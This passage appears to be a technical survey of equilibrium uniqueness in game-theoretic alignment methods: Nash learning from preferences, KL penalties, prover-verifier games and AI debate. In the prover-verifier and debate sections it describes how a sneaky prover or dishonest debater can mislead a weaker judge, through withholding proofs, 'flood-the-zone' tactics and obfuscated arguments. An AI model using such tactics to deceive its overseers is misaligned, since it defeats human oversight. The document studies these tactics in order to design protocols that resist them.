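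The equilibrium is unique because the margins between different responses are odd numbers. Every equilibrium policy must have an expected margin of exactly zero against each response that appears in at least one equilibrium, which gives a system of linear equations for the probabilities. The matrix of this system has zeros on its diagonal and odd numbers elsewhere. If the number of these responses were even, the determinant would be odd, and therefore nonzero, so the only solution would set every probability to zero. The number of responses must therefore be odd. In that case the equations determine the probabilities up to a common factor, which is fixed because the probabilities sum to 1.

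Brandl and colleagues also show that elections with several maximal lotteries are exceptional. An arbitrarily small change in the votes can turn any such election into one with a single maximal lottery, and an election with a single maximal lottery still has only one after any small enough change. An election with several maximal lotteries has infinitely many, because any mixture of two maximal lotteries is also a maximal lottery.

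This kind of uniqueness doesn't guarantee that developers who survey the same public will train the same policy. Suppose 51% of the public prefers answer A to answer B. The solution for the whole public is always A, but a developer who asks 101 people will find a majority for B about 42% of the time. If two developers each run such a survey, they'll train opposite policies nearly half the time, even though each has computed the unique solution of their own game.

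How often the solution involves chance depends on how often majorities form cycles. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, with 15 voters whose preferences follow a spatial model, a majority winner existed 98% of the time with three candidates but only 59% of the time with fifty. A language model can give far more than fifty responses to a prompt. Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that a single winning response is unlikely for a request such as a summary of the French Revolution, but they expect a group of good summaries, each of which would beat any summary outside the group.

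### Ties, duplicates and near-duplicates

If exactly half the population prefers each of two responses, every policy over the two is a maximal lottery. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, assume there are no ties. They consider this mild because an odd number of labellers guarantees it and a more precise comparison can resolve any tie that remains. The assumption is mathematically reasonable, but as the survey example shows, a more precise comparison of two nearly equal responses may mostly reflect who happened to be in the sample.

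People split evenly between exact duplicates, such as two copies of "red" in the set of possible responses. In the colour cycle, the two copies together must still get one third of the probability, but they can share it in any proportion. This kind of non-uniqueness is harmless, because a user can't tell the copies apart.

Voting theorists also study clones, which are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. Two wordings of the same answer might be clones. The total probability of a group of clones doesn't depend on how many there are, so nobody can increase an answer's share by submitting it in ten wordings. Brandl and colleagues prove a stronger property called composition consistency, which means that the clones also divide their total as they would if voters were choosing only among them. If 51% of people prefer one of two wordings, that wording gets the group's whole share.

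Real paraphrases are rarely exact clones, since a few people will rank some third response between them. The guarantee then no longer applies, and the effect can be large. Suppose 50.5% of people prefer A to B, so the solution gives A probability 1. Suppose we then add A′, a light rewording of A, and 50.5% prefer A′ to A, but 50.5% prefer B to A′. The majorities now form a cycle with equal margins, and the unique solution gives each response probability one third. Adding A′ has raised B's probability from zero to one third, even though the shares of people who prefer A and A′ to B differ by only one percentage point.

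Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates are common in generated text, because a model samples many paraphrases of a few substantive answers. They discuss the problem for reward models, which can treat the number of paraphrases as evidence of what people want. Maximal lotteries avoid that error when the clones are exact. But in the example above, the margins are so small that a slight change in wording reverses one of them.

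### What a zero duality gap certifies

Researchers often measure how close a trained policy is to an equilibrium by its duality gap, which is the total amount the two players could gain by deviating. If both players use the same policy, the gap is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate against that policy exceeds one half. The gap is zero exactly when the policy is a maximal lottery.

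A gap of zero therefore shows that a policy is a solution, but it identifies the policy only if there is just one solution. When answering and refusing are tied, a model that always answers and a model that always refuses both have a gap of zero.

In practice, training stops at a small gap rather than at zero, so more policies count as solutions. If 50.5% of people prefer A to B, always giving A is the only exact solution. But the best rival to a policy that always gives B wins only 50.5% of comparisons, so always giving B has a gap of 0.01. A developer who accepts any gap up to 0.01 therefore accepts every policy over the two responses.

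### What the KL penalty selects

Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π, μ), which is the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero if the policies are identical and grows as π puts more weight on responses that are rare under μ. The first player's payoff becomes

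P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ),

where τ is a positive weight. They give two reasons for the penalty. The preference model may be accurate only for responses like those the reference policy produces, and a developer may want to stay close to a policy already known to be safe. Neither reason is about choosing between equilibria.

The penalised game still has exactly one equilibrium among policies that use only responses the reference policy can give. The penalty is strictly convex, so each fixed opponent has a single best response. If there were two equilibria, interchangeability would make both of the first player's policies best responses to the same opponent, which is impossible. Any positive weight on the penalty is enough, which was not true of the bonus for randomising in the stag hunt. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty (2026)* identifies the equilibrium as a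 quantal response equilibrium, a concept from behavioural economics in which players choose better options more often but not always.

A short argument shows which policy the penalty selects. Let π_τ be the penalised equilibrium and π₀ any equilibrium of the game without a penalty. A player facing π_τ in the penalised game can't gain by switching to π₀, so

P(π₀ ≻ π_τ) − τ KL(π₀, μ) + τ KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ 1/2.

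But π₀ is a maximal lottery, so P(π₀ ≻ π_τ) is at least 1/2. Together, the two facts imply that KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ KL(π₀, μ), so the penalised equilibrium is never further from the reference policy than any unpenalised equilibrium.

As τ shrinks towards zero, the most that any rival can gain against π_τ shrinks too, so π_τ approaches the set of unpenalised equilibria. Because π_τ is never further from μ than the nearest member of that set, it converges to that member. If two responses are exact duplicates, such as two copies of "red", and the reference policy gives one three times as often as the other, the penalised equilibrium does the same, whatever the value of τ.

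At the equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to μ(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ), which gives a simple formula when there are only two responses. Suppose the reference policy μ gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, people prefer A with probability 0.5 + e, and τ is 0.1. A's win rate against any mixture of the two is e higher than B's, so the odds of A are 4 × exp(e/0.1). The table shows the probability of A for this reference policy and for one that gives A with probability 0.2.

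| Share of people who prefer A | No penalty | Reference gives A 0.8 | Reference gives A 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 50% | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 49% | 0 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Without the penalty, a two-percentage-point change in public opinion moves the policy from always A to always B. With it, the same change moves the probability of A by about 3.2 points, so the result is much less sensitive to who was in the survey. But the reference policy now largely determines the outcome. If opinion were tied, two developers with the same preference data but different starting models would have models that give A 80% and 20% of the time.

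This influence extends well beyond ties. In the bottom row, 60% of people prefer B, yet the first model still gives A 60% of the time. A rival that always gave B would win 56% of comparisons against it. About 64% of people would have to prefer B before the model gave B as often as A. Lowering the penalty weight τ reduces the effect when opinion is uneven. With τ at 0.01, the entry for 49% falls from 0.78 to 0.60. At an exact tie, the model reproduces the reference policy's proportions however small the penalty is.

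The penalty makes the specification unique by using the reference policy to select the equilibrium, but nobody chose that policy for its answers to close questions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest comparing a model that has had only its initial training on text to a random dictatorship, a voting rule that draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. The voters are the people who wrote the training text, and those who wrote more are more likely to be drawn. If the reference policy is anything like this, the penalised equilibrium's answers to close questions depend partly on how much each person wrote.

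Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution changes more smoothly with the population than reward maximisation does. In their example, the preferences of three types of people form a cycle among three responses. When one type's share changes from 1/3 to 1/3 − ε, the Nash solution gives two responses probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and the third 1/3 − ε, while a reward-maximising policy switches completely from one response to another when ε changes sign. The Nash solution is smoother inside a cycle, but between two nearly tied responses the unpenalised version jumps as reward maximisation does.

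### Choosing the payoff

A developer could also change the game's payoffs. Shi and colleagues replace the payoff P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)), where Ψ can be almost any function. They work out which functions preserve the solution's good properties.

One such property is Smith consistency. When there are no ties, the Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. If there is a majority winner, the set contains only that response. A game is Smith consistent if all its solutions use only responses in the Smith set, so the property holds whichever equilibrium training finds.

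Shi and colleagues prove that, when Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the game is Smith consistent if and only if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, which makes the game symmetric between the players, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t < 1/2. The solutions of such a game also mix several responses whenever there is no majority winner. Symmetry is not needed to guarantee only that a majority winner is the unique solution when one exists. For that, it is enough that Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t < 1/2 and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) whenever t > 1/2.

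Shi and colleagues interpret this breadth as robustness, since a learned preference model is in effect a distorted version of people's true preferences. They also warn that several preference models used in practice don't guarantee that the probabilities for the two orders of a pair sum to 1. When they don't sum to 1, the game is not symmetric, and its solution may include responses outside the Smith set.

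Because the property is so broad, it also leaves a lot undecided. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. All three responses are in the Smith set. In a three-way cycle, each response's share of the solution is proportional to the size of the payoff between the other two. If the payoff is the raw margin, A gets 33%, B 22% and C 44%. If it is the cube of the margin, the shares are 27%, 8% and 65%. If it depends only on which response wins, each gets a third. All three games are Smith-consistent, and each has a single solution.

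Brandl and colleagues offer a reason to prefer the raw margins. They show that, under mild background conditions, the only voting rule over lotteries that satisfies both composition consistency and population consistency is the one that returns all maximal lotteries. Population consistency means that a lottery chosen by two separate electorates must also be acceptable to the two combined. Cubing the margins violates this requirement. The argument will persuade a developer who accepts both requirements, and population consistency is natural if the data come from several groups of raters.

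### Matching a target policy

Some researchers think a policy shouldn't always give the response the majority prefers, because if 51% of people prefer it, the policy ignores the other 49%. An alternative target, preference matching, gives each response with a probability that reflects its support. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard statistical model of comparisons, each response y has a score r(y), and people prefer y to y′ with probability exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))). The matching policy gives y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so with two responses and a 51% majority, it gives them 51% and 49% of the time. At the equilibrium of the ordinary preference game, the policy always gives the response with the highest score.

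Shi and colleagues prove that no reasonable choice of payoffs in a two-player game fixes this. They consider a target policy π* that gives every response some probability, and a table of payoffs that satisfies two assumptions:

1. Every response has the same payoff against itself, and this constant depends neither on the target nor on the number of responses.
2. The payoff of response i against response j is f(π*(i)/π*(j)), where f is a smooth function that also depends neither on the target nor on the number of responses.

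The assumptions reflect that a developer who compares two responses can learn about their relative support, but not about their absolute shares among all possible responses. By the theorem, no such table makes π* the unique solution for every target.

The result depends on requiring a unique solution. Without that requirement, a table in which every payoff is the same would satisfy the assumptions. Every policy, including the target, would solve that game, so it would be useless as a specification. The proof also uses uniqueness. Shi and colleagues show that if π* is the only solution, the opponent's equilibrium strategy must use every response, so π* must hold the opponent to the same payoff whichever response the opponent gives. They take at least five responses, move a little probability from one to another while holding the rest fixed, and compare the resulting equations. No function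 f satisfies these equations for all targets while keeping the solution unique.

The result has a narrow exception. If the payoffs may depend on n, the number of possible responses, a payoff of n − 1 for identical responses and −π*(j)/π*(i) for different ones works. A developer can't use this payoff for a language model because n is extremely large and unknown.

The theorem also applies only to games without a penalty. Suppose people follow the Bradley-Terry model and the payoff is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other, which equals r(y) − r(y′). With a KL penalty of weight 1 and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium is the matching policy. With any other reference policy, each response's share is its matching share multiplied by its reference probability, rescaled so that the shares sum to 1. A developer can therefore reach the target by adding information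 through the reference policy, but an actual language model is far from uniform over possible responses.

### A bound for every maximal lottery

Some guarantees hold even when the equilibrium is not unique. Voting theorists use a quantity called distortion to measure how much worse the outcome can be when a voting rule uses only how people rank options, not how strongly they feel. In the metric version, people and options are points in a space, and each person prefers options that are closer. The distortion of a voting rule is then the largest possible ratio between people's average distance to the option it picks and their average distance to the best option.

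A majority winner has a distortion of at most 3. Let d be the distance between the winner and the best option. At least half of the people prefer the winner to the best option. They are at least as close to the winner, so each of them is at least d/2 from the best option, and the average distance to the best option is at least d/4. The others are each at most d further from the winner than from the best option. They make up at most half of the people, so they add at most d/2 to the average, which is at most twice the average distance to the best option. The average distance to the winner is therefore at most three times the average distance to the best option.

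*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion (2026)* reports that Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu showed that a maximal lottery has the same bound when there is no majority winner. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier (2023)* defines the rule as drawing a candidate from any equilibrium of the game, and its analysis uses only properties that all equilibria share. A developer can therefore rely on the bound without knowing which maximal lottery training will find.

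The members of the set can still differ substantially in quality. Suppose half the people are at A, and the other half are almost midway between A and B but slightly nearer to B. The vote is a tie, so every policy over A and B is a maximal lottery. If A and B are one unit apart, the average distance is about 0.25 to A and 0.75 to B. Always giving A is optimal, tossing a coin is twice as bad, and always giving B is three times as bad. All of these policies satisfy the bound, and which one is better can't be determined from comparisons alone.

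These distances are a modelling assumption, and people's reactions to chatbot answers may not behave like distances. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning also "achieves optimal welfare guarantees" in the language-model alignment setting.

### Leaders, followers and additional players

The proof that the equilibrium is unique under a KL penalty assumes two players who move simultaneously. Recent variants change either the number of players or the order of play.

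In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, the follower sees the leader's actual response before giving its own. Without a penalty, the follower picks the response that beats the leader's by the most, so the leader should choose the response whose worst head-to-head result is best. The leader gains nothing by randomising, because the follower sees the outcome. A strict majority winner is still the leader's unique solution. In the cycle with majorities of 70%, 65% and 60%, the worst results are 40% for A, 30% for B and 35% for C, so the leader always gives A, whose probability in the simultaneous game is only one third.

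In Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle, the game has only one solution when the players move simultaneously, but not when they move in sequence. Every colour wins one third of the votes against its strongest rival, so every policy is optimal for the leader.

A KL penalty on each player makes the equilibrium unique again. The follower has a single best reply to each response, so each response has a fixed value for the leader. The leader then has a single best trade-off between value and distance from its reference policy. But if the follower's reference policy treats the three colours alike, all three have the same value for the leader, so the leader's equilibrium policy is exactly its reference policy at any penalty weight.

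With more than two players, the equilibrium is not unique even when a clear majority prefers one response. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. Each player gives a response, and each person rewards the player whose response they like best, splitting the reward equally among identical responses. With two players, the only equilibrium is for both to always give A. With three players, all giving A is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched to B would collect 40% of the rewards instead of a third. There are three equilibria in which two players give A and one gives B, one for each choice of who gives B, and a symmetric equilibrium in which every player gives A with probability 0.8.

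These equilibria are not interchangeable. If each player follows the equilibrium in which it alone gives B, all three give B, and any of them could then gain by switching to A. A small KL penalty doesn't remove the multiplicity. In the equilibria where only one player gives B, every player would lose by switching, so a slightly altered version of each remains an equilibrium under the penalty.

The guarantee in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* covers symmetric equilibria, and the example suggests why they are useful. At the symmetric equilibrium, each player receives a third of the rewards on average, and no player can do better by deviating. So a developer who shows each user two independent samples from the 0.8 policy wins at least two thirds of the rewards on average against any rival that shows one response. Two samples from the policy that always gives A would win only 60% against a rival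 that gives B.

The symmetric solution also gives the minority some weight. As the number of players grows, the probability of A at the symmetric equilibrium falls towards 60%, the preference-matching share. Shi and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns two-player games.

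## Theorems on prover-verifier and debate games

In a preference game, the best response is whatever people prefer. But some questions, such as whether a program meets its specification, have a correct answer regardless of anyone's preferences, and the person asking may be unable to check it alone. Prover-verifier and debate games reward capable systems for convincing a weaker judge. Whether their equilibria give correct answers depends heavily on which player commits first.

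### Completeness and soundness

The standard of success for these games comes from interactive proofs in computational complexity theory. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power has to answer a yes-or-no question, and a powerful prover sends it messages. The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the correct answer is yes. It is sound if no prover can trick it into saying yes when the correct answer is no.

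Anil and colleagues turn this into a game by giving each player a loss to minimise:

verifier's loss = average of −log(probability the verifier gives to the correct answer)

prover's loss = average of −log(probability the verifier gives to "yes")

The prover argues for yes whether or not it is the correct answer. Both players gain from a convincing proof when the answer is yes, but their interests are opposed when it is no. The analysis assumes that the verifier has at least one complete and sound strategy, an assumption that can fail for language models. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a model judging arguments near the limit of its competence may reject good ones and miss the flaws in bad ones.

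### Eight orders of play

Players choose a strategy by fixing the weights of a neural network. The eight versions of the game differ in who chooses first and in when the problem appears. The table shows what Anil and colleagues prove about each version. A good protocol is one that is complete and sound.

| Order of events | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
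|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, problem | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | The prover sends nothing informative |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |
| Problem, both players at once | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |
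| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |

The last four rows fail for the same reason. A verifier that chooses its strategy after the problem appears can choose a constant rule that always outputs the right answer to that problem. This rule has zero loss without using the prover's message, but it is useless for the next problem.

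### The binary erasure example

Anil and colleagues illustrate the other failures with a small problem they call the binary erasure channel. A number x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is yes if x is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can always send a blank, but it can send "0" only when x is 0 and "1" only when x is 1, so a "1" proves that the answer is yes. In the good protocol, the prover sends "1" whenever it can and the verifier says yes only to "1".

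If the players choose at the same time, the game has a babbling equilibrium like the one in the drink game. When the prover always sends a blank, the verifier can do no better than give yes a probability of one half. When the verifier does that whatever it receives, the prover has no reason to send anything else. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem because neither player can adopt the good protocol alone. The equilibrium survives only because the prover never sends a "1", so the verifier does equally well whether or not it would trust one. If the prover sent "1" even occasionally, the verifier would do strictly better by trusting it.

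If the prover commits first, the good protocol is no longer an equilibrium. A prover that commits to revealing x has an infinite loss, because the verifier gives yes a probability of zero whenever x is 0. A prover that always sends a blank has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so it prefers to send blanks. More generally, the verifier's best reply to any message is to give yes a probability equal to the share of yes cases among the times the prover sends that message. These probabilities average one half whatever the prover does. Lowering the probability from one half adds more to the prover's loss than raising it by the same amount removes, so the prover does best when the probability is always one half. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true.

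If the verifier commits first, it can commit to saying yes only when the prover sends "1". The prover's best reply is to send "1" when it can, which gives the verifier a loss of zero. A verifier that says no when the correct answer is yes, or that a prover can fool, has a positive loss, so it would do better to switch to the good protocol.

The same contrast appears when the players learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each player's parameters to reduce its loss. Anil and colleagues prove that simultaneous learning reaches the good protocol in this example if the prover starts by sending every message some of the time, and the verifier learns much faster than the prover and never becomes completely certain. When x is 0, the prover may end up sending any mixture of "0" and blanks, which is harmless because the verifier rejects both. If the prover instead learns as a leader,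 it ends up sending only blanks. A prover that treats the verifier's current rule as fixed sends "1" more often, because "1" is more convincing than a blank. A leading prover also accounts for how each "1" it sends makes its blanks less convincing, and this second effect is larger.

### Protocols that sometimes fail

The results so far are about verifiers that no prover can fool. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows how much depends on this restriction. It calls a protocol valid if its worst-case error rates on true and false claims add up to less than 1. A verifier that ignores its input and tosses a coin has a total of exactly 1, so any valid protocol does better than that, and repeating it can make both errors small.

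Allowing a small risk of error makes proofs much more powerful. A verifier that is never fooled can handle only problems in NP, whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. If the verifier accepts that risk and asks random questions over several rounds, it can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE includes many problems outside NP.

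Hammond and Adam-Day prove that when errors are possible, a valid protocol may not be an equilibrium of Anil and colleagues' game, and an equilibrium may not be valid. This holds even when the verifier leads. In their example, the problems are the numbers 0 to 3 and the claim is that the number is odd. The verifier always accepts the message "1", accepts "2" with probability 5/8 and "0" with probability 3/8, and never accepts "3". The prover sends "1" for odd numbers and "0" for even ones. The protocol is valid because the prover always convinces the verifier of a true claim, and no strategy available to it would get a false claim accepted with probability above 5/8. But the prover would gain by sending "2" instead of "0" when the number is 2, so the protocol is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium requires the prover to lie as well as it can, which validity does not require. If the verifier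 is never fooled, all lies do equally badly and this difference disappears.

An equilibrium can be invalid because the verifier minimises its average loss, which depends mostly on common problems. Suppose that 98% of problems are common, half of them true claims and half false, and that the remaining 2% consists of one rare true claim and one rare false claim. Suppose also that the verifier has three checking rules, none of which uses the prover's messages. The first is right about every common problem and wrong about both rare ones. The other two are wrong only about common false claims, and each accepts a different half of them. Tossing a coin between these two rules is a valid protocol, because it accepts every true claim and accepts no false claim more than half the time. But the verifier with the lowest average loss uses the first rule 92% of the time. It therefore rejects the rare true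 claim 92% of the time and accepts the rare false one equally often, so the two error rates add up to far more than 1.

The repaired protocol, which Hammond and Adam-Day call nip, allows several rounds of messages and replaces the average losses with worst-case ones. If C is the highest error rate on any true claim and S the highest on any false claim, the verifier's loss is C + S and the prover's loss is C − S. They prove that a pair of strategies is valid if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium of this game with the verifier leading.

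The proof sets the tolerance for "approximate" so that the verifier qualifies whenever its total error is below 1. A protocol with errors of 0.45 and 0.5 is therefore a solution, and so is one with errors of 0.01 and 0.01. The theorem rules out useless protocols, but training determines which useful one results. A verifier also can't learn to handle its worst case from data that don't contain it. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third player that searches for the problems on which the verifier does worst, and prove that this preserves the equilibria.

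### Helpful and sneaky provers

A language model usually has to produce a solution as well as defend it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) study a version of the game for mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. The verifier gives each proposed solution a score between 0 and 1. The prover should write correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role, and in both roles it should aim for a high score. Any solution that fits the role gets a higher reward than any that doesn't, and among those that fit, the reward rises with the score. The verifier's loss depends on how well it separates correct solutions from incorrect ones.

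Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold if and only if the verifier and the helpful prover belong to a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier leads. Completeness means that the helpful prover always produces a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. The proof lets the prover use any deterministic rule, so it can always find a correct solution if one exists. It also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss, as a perfect grader would. Developers train a small verifier to learn what happens when the judge is imperfect, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

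Every equilibrium of this game is good, but there are many. In equilibrium, a verifier can reject correct solutions of a kind that its helpful prover never writes. One verifier might accept only solutions that use algebra, and another only solutions that work through the arithmetic in words. Each works perfectly with its own prover, but if a developer swaps the provers, both verifiers reject everything. The accepted style is a convention, as in the drink game, but a mismatch is safer here because both verifiers are sound, so they reject correct solutions but never accept an incorrect one.

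Requiring one model to be both correct and easy to check reduced its accuracy in Kirchner and colleagues' training runs. Kim and Lee (2026) separate the two tasks in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver to be correct, then fix it and train a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that the verifier can check. A faithful translator is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer, and a sneaky one for arguing for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria with the verifier leading are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. Completeness now requires the verifier to accept only the faithful translations whose answers are correct. If the solver is right 80% of the time, the verifier therefore accepts 80% of the faithful translations at equilibrium. The proof again assumes a perfect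 grader.

### How the follower breaks ties

In a Stackelberg game, the follower may have several best responses. The optimistic definition of equilibrium assumes that the follower chooses the one that is best for the leader, and the pessimistic definition assumes that it chooses the one that is worst for the leader. Anil and colleagues avoid choosing between these definitions by assuming in a footnote that equilibria are unique.

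This assumption fails in the binary erasure example. Suppose the verifier commits to saying yes only to "1", and the prover must choose its whole strategy before seeing x. Whenever x is 0, the verifier gives yes zero probability, so the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it plans to send when x is 1. The prover is therefore indifferent between presenting the proof and withholding it. It presents the proof under the optimistic definition, so the good protocol is an equilibrium, but withholds it under the pessimistic definition, so the verifier's loss is infinite too.

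A pessimistic verifier can avoid this by hedging. If it gives yes a probability of 0.99 after a "1" and 0.01 after anything else, the prover's losses are finite, and the prover strictly prefers to send "1" when it can. The verifier's loss is about 0.01. A smaller hedge reduces this loss further, but removing the hedge brings back the tie, so no commitment is exactly optimal.

The optimistic definition has a different flaw. Suppose there are two problems whose answer is no, and a prover can fool the verifier on only one of them. The prover's average loss is infinite because of the other problem, so it gains nothing by fooling the verifier. An optimistic verifier assumes the prover won't try, so an unsound protocol counts as an equilibrium. Both flaws disappear if the prover sees the problem before choosing its strategy, because it then has a strict incentive to prove each true claim and exploit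 each weakness. Of the two orders of play that Anil and colleagues prove safe, only this one is safe regardless of how the prover breaks ties.

Hammond and Adam-Day build the pessimistic rule into their definition, so their verifier minimises its loss against the worst of the prover's equilibrium responses. This is the natural choice for a safety guarantee, especially as an approximate equilibrium allows the prover many nearly optimal responses. Kirchner and colleagues, and Kim and Lee, assume only that the prover responds optimally. Their results hold whichever optimal response the prover chooses, because the verifier's loss is the same for all of them. For example, a helpful prover's best responses are all correct and all get the highest score the verifier gives any correct solution. The same reasoning applies to the other roles.

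### Truth in debate

Debate is a zero-sum game, so replies that are equally good for the follower are equally good for the leader, and all equilibria have the same value. But this value measures only how often each side wins, and it can be the same whether the debaters tell the truth or lie.

Suppose two debaters each give either a true answer or a false one. If their answers differ, the judge picks the true one with probability 1/2 + g. If their answers match, each debater wins half the time. When g is positive, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to tell the truth. When g is zero, perhaps because the judge can't follow the argument, lying is also an equilibrium strategy, and the value of the game is still one half. When g is negative, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to lie.

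*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) accordingly calls a debate truth-promoting if every outcome that can occur under any Nash equilibrium strategy is accurate. A weaker version allows an error of up to ε. The size of g also matters in practice because, as in a preference game with a narrow majority, training that stops near an equilibrium could stop at the wrong policy, which here means lying.

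### Prover-estimator debate

In a recursive debate, the debaters divide a claim into smaller ones until a person can judge one of them directly. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an "obfuscated argument". Suppose x is the product of two very large primes and the dishonest debater claims that x is prime. Both debaters can tell from a fast test that this is false. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor of x. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor x to find out which, and there is no known efficient way to do that.

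Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the honest debater's task. One player, the prover, answers the question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, only has to state probabilities. The debate then proceeds in steps:

1. The estimator states the probability that the answer to the question is yes, and the prover earns a small reward to the extent that this agrees with its own answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right, and then divides the claim into q subclaims.
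3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims' answers. The protocol compares its earlier probability for the claim with the one implied by these new estimates. The prover earns the difference if it predicted the right direction and pays it if it predicted the wrong one.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. After d levels of division, a person judges the final claim, and the protocol compares the estimator's last probability with that judgement.

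The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If the estimator knows that one of ten subclaims is false but not which, it can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which one is false either, so it will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the error falls to about one point, so the prover gains very little by obfuscating.

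The guarantee depends on two assumptions, provability and stability. Provability means that a single prover strategy can correctly answer the question and every subclaim. Stability limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, an argument that most studies support a drug is stable with ρ = 4 if two thirds of them do. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be correct has ρ = 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to overturn it.

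The available reward is s = 1/ρ^(d+1) in the first step and grows by a factor of ρ each round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, when both assumptions hold, an honest prover earns at least s on average against any estimator. They also prove that, for any prover, an estimator with somewhat more computing power limits that prover's reward to about s times the share of questions it answers correctly, so a prover that lies earns less.

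Their equilibrium theorem follows from these two bounds. Suppose each assumption fails on at most a share εs of questions, and each player is within εs of its best payoff. An honest prover could then earn at least (1 − 2ε)s. A prover that is wrong on a share γ of questions earns at most (1 − γ + ε)s, plus the estimator's tolerance of up to εs. In an approximate equilibrium with the prover leading, the prover can't fall short of the honest payoff by more than its own tolerance of at most εs. So γ is less than 5ε, and every such equilibrium gives the right answer to more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions.

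These conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4 and three levels of division, s is 1/256. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires ε = 0.01, so each player must be within about 0.00004 of its best payoff, and each assumption must hold on all but about 0.004% of questions. Each further level divides both figures by four. The estimator's compute also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so that number has to be small. The guarantee is an average, so the remaining 5% could include the questions that matter most.

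If stability fails, honest provers with delicate arguments lose, but dishonest provers still gain nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Their July 2026 revision corrects this.

Leading is safe for this prover because the rules for judging are fixed in advance and the follower is a rival. In the binary erasure example, leading resulted in failure because the follower was the judge, who adapted to whatever the prover did.

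Even when every equilibrium gives correct answers, the prover's arguments can differ between equilibria. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that debaters could hide information by choosing which subclaims to make, and they leave this problem to future work.

### Full implementation and Maskin's condition

Economists were studying the requirement that every equilibrium be acceptable long before AI debate was proposed. In their setting, a designer wants the outcome to depend on facts that the players know and the designer doesn't. The designer writes the rules of a game, called a mechanism. The mechanism implements the designer's goal if every equilibrium produces the right outcome, whatever the facts are. Eric Maskin found a condition, now called Maskin monotonicity, that a goal must meet for any mechanism to implement it.

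*Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) states the condition in terms of a "whistle-blower". If two possible states of the world, θ and θ′, call for different outcomes, and a is the right outcome in θ, then there must be a player (the whistle-blower) and an alternative outcome b such that the player likes a at least as much as b in θ but strictly prefers b to a in θ′.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the true state is θ′ but the players follow an equilibrium of the mechanism that produces a in state θ. If no player's preferences have changed in the required way, nobody gains by deviating, so this behaviour is also an equilibrium in θ′ and produces the wrong outcome. A whistle-blower is a player who would gain by deviating and so break the equilibrium. In the drink example, if everyone acts as if the person wants tea when they want coffee, the person is the whistle-blower.

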